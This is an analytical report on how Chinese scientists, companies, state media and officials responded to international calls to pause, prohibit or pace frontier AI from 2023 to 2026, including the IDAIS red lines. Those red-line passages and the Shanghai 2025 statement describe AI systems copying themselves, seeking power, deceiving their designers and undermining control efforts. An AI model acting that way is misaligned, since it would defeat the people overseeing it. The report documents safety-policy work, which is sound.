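# Chinese scientists and institutions in calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

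## What the calls asked for and who shapes AI policy in China

Since 2023, a small group of Chinese scientists and institutions has signed or supported international calls to pause the training of the most capable AI systems, or to prohibit AI that would far outperform people. Most of these calls came from abroad. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched the two best known, in March 2023 and October 2025. Over the same years, Chinese leaders and diplomats began to speak about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A government can worry about loss of control, and even legislate on it, without wanting AI training to stop. Whether Chinese policy also took up the demand to stop is therefore a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing four demands that people often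 confuse.

### Four demands

All four concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The earliest of these calls, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, though Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how to verify it. If companies could not agree on a pause quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research would continue, and products already on the market would remain available. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount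 of computation used in a training run.

The letter asked for a pause of "at least six months", set no maximum, and did not make restarting depend on finished protocols. The institute conceded that the wider governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. On a plain reading, then, the pause could end once six months had passed, whether or not the work was done. To those who worried that other countries would catch up, the institute replied that six months was too short for that. This may have reassured Americans, but it gave Beijing little reason to support a pause. No Chinese developer had publicly shown a model at GPT-4's level by then, so the halt would have fallen almost entirely on American companies.

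A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should ever have or be given, whoever develops it. Chinese and Western scientists had been drafting such lines since 2023, but the broadest public appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the UN General Assembly that September. The organisers do not endorse a fixed list, but their examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and letting systems copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. They asked governments to agree on the lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026, and the prohibitions would have no expiry date.

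Most training would continue under red lines, but a red line can make a single developer pause for a stated reason. One of the organisers' examples forbids the *development* of systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them, so a company whose model failed that test would have to stop work on it. The organisers also cite OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company would halt further development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

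The third demand is a conditional prohibition. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. About 65,000 people had signed by the time of the institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

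The proposed prohibition would not stop any AI that exists today, and how soon it would stop anything depends on the definition. The launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), sets a lower bar, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which a developer would reach sooner. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, denied that this was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a fair description of the intent, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus, who would enforce the ban or whose public would have to agree. With the statement, the institute released a poll of Americans in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

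Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them. The word spread in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that it asked only for preparation. In September, Dario Amodei, who heads the American company Anthropic, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down now but said that training would continue. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

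Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned the idea into proposals for a law and rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company with a much more capable new model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. Amodei put no numbers on the thresholds. Anthropic meanwhile moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In practice, then, pacing can include something much like a short pause by one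 company on one model.

| Demand | What would stop | For whom | How long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories; in practice a handful | At least six months | The calendar |
| Red lines | Specified behaviours, capabilities and uses | Every developer and user, through national law and a treaty | Permanently | Nothing |
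| Conditional prohibition (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, with no enforcer named | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety, plus public support |
| Pacing (2026) | Nothing outright; new models wait before helping to build successors, and regulators can hold back unsafe ones | Frontier companies, in the United States first | 60 to 90 days per model, extendable | The end of the wait, or safety measures that match the capability |

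Each proposal would have a different effect on a Chinese company about to train a model somewhat stronger than any yet released. A pause set at the current frontier would make the company wait. Red lines would let it train the model, provided that the model did not, for example, copy itself without permission. The prohibition would affect the company only if the model came close to superintelligence. Pacing would also let it train the model, but if China adopted a similar law, the company could not immediately use the finished model to help develop the next one. Chinese scientists who support red lines and Chinese officials who want humans to stay in control have therefore not asked this company to stop.

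### Who advises and who decides

The Communist Party leadership has the highest authority over AI in China. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, sets national plans, including a 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services and writes the main rules on generative AI with other ministries. The foreign ministry presents China's position at the United Nations and answers foreign reporters, but it has no power over which models Chinese laboratories train.

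Scientists hold none of these powers, though some have unusually good access to the people who do. The most senior are the academicians, life members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose institutions send advisory reports to the leadership. The Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, invites scholars to lecture at its study sessions. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the 2018 session on AI, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the one in April 2025. University deans sit on expert committees. Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, has chaired the AI governance committee that the science ministry set up in 2019. State-backed laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory use public money to build and test models, and they host conferences where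 Chinese and foreign researchers meet.

The Chinese signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* are a fair cross-section of China's AI policy circles. They include Xue Lan; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua; Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the search company Baidu; and Yi Zeng, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng's institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai signed as organisations. No Chinese ministry or regulator signed.

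It is hard to judge how much such a signature reveals about the state's position. The party supervises Chinese public universities, so when a dean signs, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody at least tolerated it. But tolerating a signature does not mean agreeing with it, and officials can value a scientist's advice on testing AI while ignoring the same person's views on stopping its development. The advisory reports rarely become public, so outsiders can see who has access to officials and which policies they adopt, but have to guess whether and how the advice shaped those policies.

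### Development and security

Any Chinese proposal on AI has to fit the phrase *tongchou fazhan he anquan*, "coordinate development and security". Xi Jinping uses it for the economy as a whole, and it appears in the five-year plan adopted in 2021. The 2023 rules on generative AI include a close variant that gives development and security equal weight. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a single use can cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, a foreign embargo on chips, political stability and a machine that escapes its operators' control. A translated official sentence about AI *anquan* may therefore have little to do with what Western researchers call AI safety.

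The formula of coordinating development and security does not rank the two, which makes it flexible but awkward for anyone who wants a pause. A red line fits easily because it forbids one dangerous capability and allows the development of everything else. A six-month halt temporarily gives up development for the sake of security, so its advocates have to explain why it still counts as coordinating the two. They can argue that an accident the government cannot contain would damage development as well. An official who merely repeats the formula when asked about a slowdown has not changed the existing policy.

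### Ranks of state media

Because so much of the debate happens out of sight, analysts read the official press closely and care as much about who is speaking as about what is said. According to Alice Miller, a specialist in Chinese leadership politics, a comment's authority matches its issuer's place in the hierarchy. *Original Source*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS, places *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, directly under the propaganda department of the party's Central Committee and describes it as the designated platform for the party's views and future policies. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains that an editorial in *People's Daily* represents the paper and therefore the Central Committee that sponsors it.

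Articles bylined "this paper's commentator" also carry weight. *People's Daily* ran several in December 2015, as the party prepared a new stage of a discipline campaign for its officials, and the Hoover Institution study *“Core” Leaders, “Authoritative Persons”* treats them as authoritative. Other commentaries appear under pen names that are abbreviations or puns. China Media Project's *China in 2020* (2020) identifies Guo Jiping as short for "important commentary on international affairs". According to The Diplomat's *Pseudonyms With Chinese Characteristics* (2017), the similar-looking Guo Ping stands for the Cyberspace Administration. A Guo Ping article in favour of slowing AI would be remarkable because it would come from the regulator.

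In an invited interview, the guest is responsible for the opinions, and the editors are responsible only for choosing the guest and providing the space. If *People's Daily* prints an interview with a scientist who wants a slowdown, its editors evidently consider the view printable. That is informative in a controlled press, but it does not commit the party to anything.

A spokesperson's answer at a foreign ministry briefing ranks much higher, because the spokesperson speaks for the government. The China Project puts such statements alongside leaders' speeches. But such answers are narrow in scope. The spokesperson is usually replying to a reporter's question about something another country has done, and may use a stock phrase.

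*Global Times* and *China Daily* have less authority, and foreign readers often overrate them. Morris (2017) reported that experts took a *Global Times* editorial on North Korea as the Chinese government's own stance. They may have been right in that case, but by Miller's rule the editorial represented only *Global Times*, a paper published under *People's Daily*, and would need confirmation from higher up. Chinese media have changed enormously since analysts developed these methods, but Miller argued in the journal *China Leadership Monitor* that their premises still hold.

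A publication's official rank does not establish its editors' motives. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the 2025 commentaries *People's Daily* published under the pen name Zhong Sheng quoted American voices to argue that American tariffs were self-destructive. Editors could similarly use an American's call to slow AI to criticize American companies, without any interest in slowing Chinese ones.

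### Five levels of foothold

"Foothold" here means how far a demand has got in China. The conclusion will grade the calls by the five levels of foothold. The examples all concern an imaginary demand for a one-year halt to the largest training runs.

1. A personal signature. A professor in Wuhan signs an open letter asking for the halt.
2. An institution's endorsement. Her university's AI institute signs the letter in its own name.
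3. Favourable space in state media. *People's Daily* interviews her about the halt and prints her case for it without a rebuttal.
4. An official text. The State Council publishes a policy opinion that tells ministries to study a one-year halt.
5. A binding rule. The Cyberspace Administration forbids training runs above a stated size for a year and fines companies that go ahead.

At the lowest level, a name counts only if its owner has confirmed it or the organisers have checked it, because the Future of Life Institute admitted that people had maliciously added false names to the March 2023 letter after it leaked early. The third level ranges from an interview in *China Daily* to an editorial in *People's Daily*, so the grade has to be given with the outlet's rank. A demand can also skip levels, since a ministry could write a halt into a rule even if no professor had signed a letter calling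 for one.

Each demand has its own grade. If the State Council published a text on keeping AI under human control, the demand for human control would be at the fourth level, but the grade for the one-year halt would not change.

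## Chinese responses to the March 2023 pause letter

### Who signed

At least six people in mainland China and Hong Kong signed the pause letter and then discussed it with journalists. The most prominent was Zeng Yi, who is also listed, as Yi Zeng, under the later red lines call. In 2023 he was a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, directed its centre for AI ethics and governance, and belonged to a UNESCO expert group on AI ethics. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the American research institute MIRI, also lists him as a signatory of the pause letter.

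The Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* asked Zeng for his reasons that May, in *对话曾毅* (2023), by 沈湫莎 (Shen Qiusha). He answered that AI companies were all building large models, but few explained how they would guard against the dangers. He thought generative AI was moving so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He said six months would give people time to think and to fix some of the problems, but would not be enough. He regarded the figure as a suggestion, worth trying because it would be much better than no preparation.

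In this interview, Zeng said that existing AI only looked intelligent and had no real understanding. He worried that people were handing it decisions for which it could not bear responsibility, and that fabricated content was destroying trust. He evidently supported the pause without believing that GPT-4 was about to outsmart humans.

The other five appear in *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, an article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post that also ran in Communications Today as *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*. Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's AI research institute, was the most alarmed. He thought that people had only a couple of years left and that it was no use praying for a smarter AI to keep its compassion for humans. But he proposed spending the remaining time living alongside AI in the metaverse and teaching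 it to be good, which has little to do with halting training runs.

Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models. He also worried about jobs, and said he did not agree with everything in the letter. Zhao Yaxiong, a former Amazon employee who runs the software start-up Tricorder Observability, objected to the use of ChatGPT to grade research papers because it meant AI was already judging human work. Chen Yongli, founder of the start-up Edgenesis, warned against taking ChatGPT's power lightly. Alfonso Ngan, associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, talked mostly about teaching. His university planned to ask students not to use the technology for one semester while it worked out a policy.

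Of the six, only Zeng publicly defended the six-month halt itself, though the others shared the worry behind it. The Future of Life Institute told critics that signatories did not have to agree with the letter "a hundred percent". Its staff had written the text with a few outside experts and the heads of several non-profits, and everyone else first saw it when they were asked to sign.

Signing the letter does not seem to have damaged Zeng's standing in China. According to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a speaker profile from a Singapore AI conference, by April 2025 he was running his Beijing safety institute and sat on the national committee for AI governance. Officials may not have agreed with him about the pause, but they cannot have thought that signing the letter disqualified him from these posts.

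### Forged names

Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* relayed the Guardian's finding that the roughly 1,800 signatures at the time included people who had never agreed to the letter, among them Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed it. Brandon Gorrell, writing for the American outlet Pirate Wires, found the names of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates on the list. The Future of Life Institute told him that both signatures were fake and that it had removed them and tightened its checks, but Altman's name later reappeared.

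The organisers then stopped displaying new names while they continued to collect them, and vouched only for those near the top. In those first days, a Chinese name further down the list was weak evidence that the person had signed. The Future of Life Institute's checks are stricter now. It says that every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of staff. The email check alone shows only that somebody controls the address. The institute calls a signature "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration.

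The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures from around the world. A count of the Chinese names and affiliations on the list would be unreliable, because it might include forgeries and would miss people who gave no affiliation. The one name that would have been significant for Chinese policy was false. The six confirmed names are better evidence, but they are a minimum, because the *South China Morning Post* also mentioned "many other Chinese signatories" whom it did not interview.

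### A survey of 566 people

Zeng also surveyed opinion of the letter in China through an anonymous online questionnaire run by his two research centres, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By 4 April 2023, six days after the letter became public, 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered. Zeng and three colleagues reported the results in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*. They published only percentages, so the head counts below are calculated from the total of 566.

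| Answer on the pause | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| For a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| For a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Against a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Unaccounted for | 6.88% | 39 |

Zeng and his colleagues add the first two groups together and find that 33.04% supported some kind of pause and 30.57% opposed one, a difference of 14 people. If those who thought a pause would not work are instead added to those who opposed it, 60% of respondents did not back the idea. Neither sum is quite fair, since a person can want a pause and doubt that anyone would observe it. Zeng and his colleagues also describe the split as roughly 30% for, 30% against and 30% doubtful, which is a better description.

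The four published answers add up to only 93.12%. The paper doesn't explain the remaining 39 people, who may have skipped the question or chosen an option left out of the published results. They outnumber the 14 people by whom supporters lead opponents in the published answers, so the survey cannot establish that supporters outnumbered opponents even among respondents.

A more serious inconsistency concerns people who work in fields related to large models. The paper first states that they made up 45.71% of the non-supporters, and later that 45.71% of them did not support the pause. If the first is right, nearly half of the opposition came from people with a professional interest in large models. If the second is right, somewhat less than half of those people were opposed, and they could have been a small part of the opposition.

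The second version, in which 45.71% of large-model practitioners opposed the pause, fits the numbers better. The survey recorded 173 opponents, and no whole number of people out of 173 gives 45.71%, because 79 would be 45.66% and 80 would be 46.24%. But 32 out of 70 rounds to 45.71%, and 57 out of 70 rounds to 81.43%, the share of large-model practitioners who supported another of the survey's proposals. If the survey had 70 such practitioners (140 would also fit), the 32 who opposed the pause made up less than a fifth of all opponents.

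The proposal to require every large model used in social services to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance had much more support than the pause. 90.81% of respondents (514 people) agreed with it, as did 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. The question was easy to agree with because it didn't mention any drawbacks or specify what the framework would forbid. It also concerned models in use, so respondents could agree and still want companies to train whatever they liked. Still, the gap between 33% support for the pause and 91% for the framework is very large, and I doubt better wording would have closed it.

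In their written reasons, respondents who supported a pause mentioned models that nobody could explain, loss of control, misuse, unemployment, and rules that lagged behind the technology. Opponents and doubters thought that large models did more good than harm, that a real pause was impossible, or that the call was "just a show". Some thought the models were overrated and saw no point in stopping them. Others wrote that China needed both development and governance, and that meeting the challenge did not mean stopping, a position very close to the official formula of coordinating development and security.

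These figures are not a reliable measure of Chinese public opinion, because respondents chose whether to answer and the paper does not describe how they were recruited. Some 92% had already heard of giant AI models and 85% had used products based on them. The lead author had signed the letter, and his centres promote AI ethics and governance. If the questionnaire travelled mainly through their contacts, it probably reached people who worried about AI more than most, and would then have overstated support for both the pause and the framework. To its credit, the paper reports a result that was unfavourable to the letter. It is less careful with details, and attributes one opinion, about the danger of AI as a tool of national rivalry, to 0.15% of participants, which is less than one person.

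Despite these faults, the survey is of some limited use. About a third of respondents wanted any kind of pause, in a sample that a signatory of the letter collected during the week when the letter was most in the news.

### The companies' case against a pause

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, responded to the letter within a day. On 30 March he wrote on the social network Weibo that *not* developing such AI models would be the biggest security risk, because they would bring a new industrial revolution. By "security" he presumably meant national security, where the danger is that a country falls behind. Liu (2023) reported the post for *China Daily* in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry*. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) reported his view that the potential risks of GPT-5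 would not affect the development of Chinese models.

Zhou also conceded that a moratorium would not stop China from developing its own models, since China was "in all honesty two years away" from GPT-4, the South China Morning Post quoted him as writing. If so, he was objecting to the idea that anyone should hold these models back, rather than to the effect of this particular pause on Chinese companies.

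He had a commercial reason to dislike that idea. On 15 March, two weeks before the letter, he had announced that Qihoo 360 would build a large language model and release products based on it as soon as possible, according to Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Reveals Large Language Model Development Plan*. He compared the work to the development of China's J-10 fighter, whose designers could not wait for a finished engine before working on the rest of the aircraft. When he later demonstrated the model, he spoke of closing the gap with GPT-4 within 24 months, according to Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model*.

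The position of the other large companies is harder to document. The main evidence is a photo caption in *China Daily*, according to which unnamed "leading Chinese tech companies" said on 30 March that they would not like to see a pause or slowdown and promised more work on responsible AI instead.

American opponents of the pause made nearly the opposite argument. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told an Australian newspaper that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). Das (2023), in *Halting AI*, a commentary for the Indian site Firstpost, extended the suspicion to the Chinese signatories. Das argued that China lacked the latest chips and so had a hidden interest in making the leader wait, as did Elon Musk, another signatory, whose own AI plans had fallen behind OpenAI's.

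The letter addressed this kind of worry by calling for a pause that would "include all key actors", so a Chinese laboratory that reached the threshold would also have had to stop. It included no plan for verifying this, but that mattered less over six months than it would have over several years. By Zhou's estimate, a Chinese company that worked at full speed throughout the pause would still have ended it 18 months behind GPT-4. The danger Schmidt described would have been real only if the pause had lasted much longer than the six-month minimum, which was not unreasonable to fear because the letter set no maximum.

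Das's theory of hidden motives is less convincing. The signatories he quotes were university staff and founders of small start-ups in cloud software and connected devices, none of whom was building a rival to GPT-4. The Chinese companies that were building one, and would have gained most from a delay in America, publicly opposed the pause.

### How the press treated the letter

*China Daily* published an opinion piece in favour of the pause on 3 April, under the paper's own name. *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) recalls the Asilomar principles of 2017, a set of 23 guidelines for AI research with more than 2,000 signatories, and the more than 100 sets of principles and other documents that followed. It warns that advanced technology increasingly puts human survival at risk. It concludes that it is time to press a "suspension button" for giant AI systems, and calls this the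 only way to stop high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable.

This is a plain endorsement, and its claim about the world is stronger than anything the six signatories told reporters, but it is vaguer than the letter about who should act. It mentions neither Chinese laboratories nor the Chinese government, and cites no official or policy. In April 2023 a reader could easily have taken "giant AI systems" to mean American ones. The caption of the photo above the text reports that Chinese companies did not want a pause, and the page did not reconcile this with the case for stopping.

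The piece gave the pause favourable space in state media, though in an English-language paper that ranks well below *People's Daily*. Four days earlier, the same paper had reported Zhou's dismissal of the letter. Other outlets also published whatever views were available. The state broadcaster CGTN (2023), drawing on Reuters, quoted the American computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed, given the reported rise in misinformation on Twitter since he had bought it. The Chinese security news site Secrss was sympathetic. Within days of the letter's publication, its editors translated the main demands and suggested that AI development might indeed have become an "out of control" race.

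Shen reported Zeng's views fairly in *Wenhui Bao*, alongside those of people who were less worried. Her main article said that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just left Google to warn about the technology, thought stopping AI was naive. Liang Zheng, deputy dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, compared AI to the car. He said manufacturers fitted brakes before cars went on general sale and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. He admitted that AI was moving unusually fast, but thought governments were responding in good time, and cited the draft rules on generative AI that China had published on 11 April. Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI, a Tsinghua spin-off that tests AI systems for flaws, wanted better tools for detecting AI-generated content and finding weaknesses in models, and like Liang did not propose stopping AI development.

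Liang's own institute published an argument for a pause. In May its English website featured *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023), in which Russell, a member of the institute's academic committee, recalled asking Microsoft whether its system had internal goals and hearing that the company had no idea. Publishing a committee member's opinion did not mean the institute had adopted it, and its deputy dean preferred gradual regulation, so the institute can hardly count as a supporter of the pause.

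### The extinction-risk statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single 22-word sentence calling for the world to give the risk of human extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among the more than 370 people who had signed at the launch: Zeng Yi, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University.

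The figure of three covers only the letter's launch. By late 2024 the list also included Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Hongwei Qin, a research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, and three academics at Hong Kong universities had also signed. The list gives signatories' posts but not their countries, so the total depends on whom one counts. A research scientist at ByteDance, for instance, might work in Beijing or in California.

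Zeng and Cai had also signed the pause letter. Ya-Qin Zhang, the former Baidu president, was a new kind of supporter, with more influence in Chinese industry than any of the six. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many leading figures elsewhere had also signed the statement after staying away from the pause letter. One was Altman, who had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The new statement had no such nuance either, but it did not call for a pause.

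The one-sentence statement was easy to sign largely because it set no threshold or deadline and gave no instructions to companies or governments. A scientist could sign it and recommend testing, a treaty, more research money or a ban, or continue to build models as before. Dori-Hacohen, whose criticism of the pause letter CGTN had quoted, signed the statement. Chinese scientists had a further reason to be comfortable signing it. The pause letter called for a measure that could delay China's own companies once they caught up, and that Zhou had already described as a danger to security. The statement put AI in the same class as epidemics and nuclear weapons, dangers that every government claims to take seriously, and left each country free to decide what to do about them. SenseTime's research director could sign it without contradicting the companies that had refused a pause in March.

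## Scientist dialogues and red lines, October 2023 to July 2025

Most of China's senior AI scientists did not sign the pause letter, though a few signed the extinction statement two months later. In October 2023 some of them began meeting Western colleagues to work out what governments should do about the danger. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter.

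The meetings became a series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). At each one, about twenty to thirty scientists and policy specialists talk for a few days, agree on a joint statement and sign it in their own names. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series.

### Oxford, October 2023

The first group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Its statement came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Russell's research centre, CHAI, published it in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four of the nineteen signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

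They wanted governments to require anyone who created, sold or used a model above some capability threshold to register it. The requirement would also cover open-source copies and derivative models. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. These measures would not stop a training run, but any enforceable pause would need a similar register, because a government cannot halt runs it does not know about.

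The shutdown proposal went further. Governments would define red lines, and operators would have to immediately terminate any AI system that crossed one, along with every copy. Developers would have to show regulators before release that their systems would not cross the lines, and for the most advanced models they would also have to show this during training. The group did not yet list any red lines.

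The Chinese version is a little stricter than the English. Developers "should" satisfy regulators in the English text, but in the Chinese they "must" prove their case to get the regulator's *pizhun*, the ordinary word for official approval, which sounds much more like a licence. In the English, the signatories believed that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese reads more naturally as "will". These differences may be accidents of translation, but the Chinese signatories evidently did not weaken the text for readers at home.

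The group also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and public agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety work in at least the same proportion. A company that did this without raising its total budget would have less money for making models stronger, which would slow it somewhat even if its models never came near a red line.

### Beijing, March 2024

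The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the second dialogue in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 expert signatories. Thirteen were Chinese, a more varied group than the four who had signed at Oxford. They included Tsinghua's Xue Lan; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who had become chairman of the Beijing Academy; and the academy's director, Wang Zhongyuan. Signatories from companies included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now known abroad as Z.ai); Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; and Tian Tian, who runs the testing firm RealAI.

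This time the group wrote the red lines down. In plain words, the five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are:

1. **Copying or improving itself.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. An exact copy counts, and so does a new system that is as capable as the original or more so.
2. **Seeking power.** No AI system should act to gain undue power or influence.
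3. **Helping to make weapons.** No AI system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
5. **Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines, or how likely it is to do so.

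The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, so a model that could copy itself violates one even if it never has. The ban on seeking power is violated only if a model tries to grab influence.

The words "and help" in the rule on self-improvement also matter. If a laboratory approved an improvement run but left the model to do all the work, the model would cross the line on a literal reading, because people had approved the run without helping. The 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposed requiring only human authorisation, which this laboratory would have given.

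To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted governments to immediately begin registering models and training runs above set thresholds. Each country would then write the red lines into its own rules, an international audit would check whether those rules met a common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. This was bold for people in the Chinese signatories' positions, because foreign auditors would be judging Chinese law and Chinese companies could lose export markets if that law fell short. The same would apply to American law.

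On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to the organisers' account in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The organisers did not name the officials or specify which proposals the officials liked, and they were unlikely to publish a lukewarm reaction. The account is decent evidence that officials were willing to hear the proposal, but weak evidence that anyone in government meant to adopt it.

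### Venice, September 2024

At the third dialogue, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the group discussed how governments could enforce red lines. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants thought highly capable systems would probably arrive in the coming decades and might arrive very soon. They therefore wanted each country's AI safety authority to meet its counterparts and agree in advance on registration, disclosure and incident reporting.

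The second proposal, the Safety Assurance Framework, kept the burden of proof on developers, as at Oxford. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require frontier developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. An international body could later set standards for verifying that each country enforced this requirement. The participants also called for more funding for verification research, so that states could check each other's claims about their models. This research would be just as useful for a pause, because the 2023 letter had left open how one would be verified.

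The Venice text cites the Beijing list, which gives five examples of the dangers the group feared. Futurism, an American technology site, found the group clear about what governments should do but vague about the actual dangers, which is fair if the Venice text is read alone.

Twelve signatories were Chinese, counting Ya-Qin Zhang, who took part but is missing from one of IDAIS's lists. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI and a professor at Tsinghua, signed for the first time, as did two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, also signed, but no serving Chinese official did.

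### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025 in Shanghai, just before the city's World AI Conference. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, co-hosted it. In earlier statements the participants had mostly treated loss of control as a future danger. This time they declared that some AI systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to keep them safe and under control.

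Capability means that a model can, for instance, hide what it is doing from its developers, while propensity means that it sometimes does so without being told to. IDAIS describes the evidence as examples and case studies, which can show that such behaviour happens but not how often. The signatories did not claim that any system had escaped human control. In its *Special Edition* (2025), Concordia AI quotes their warning that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control", and interprets their remark about present systems as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, because its head, Brian Tse, was one of the signatories.

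Some of the demands were familiar. Developers were asked to test their models, pay people to attack them in search of flaws, and monitor them before and after release. Researchers were asked to look for ways to build systems that are safe from the start, instead of adding protections later. The demands now also included "verifiable" red lines and an international body to coordinate standards and checks.

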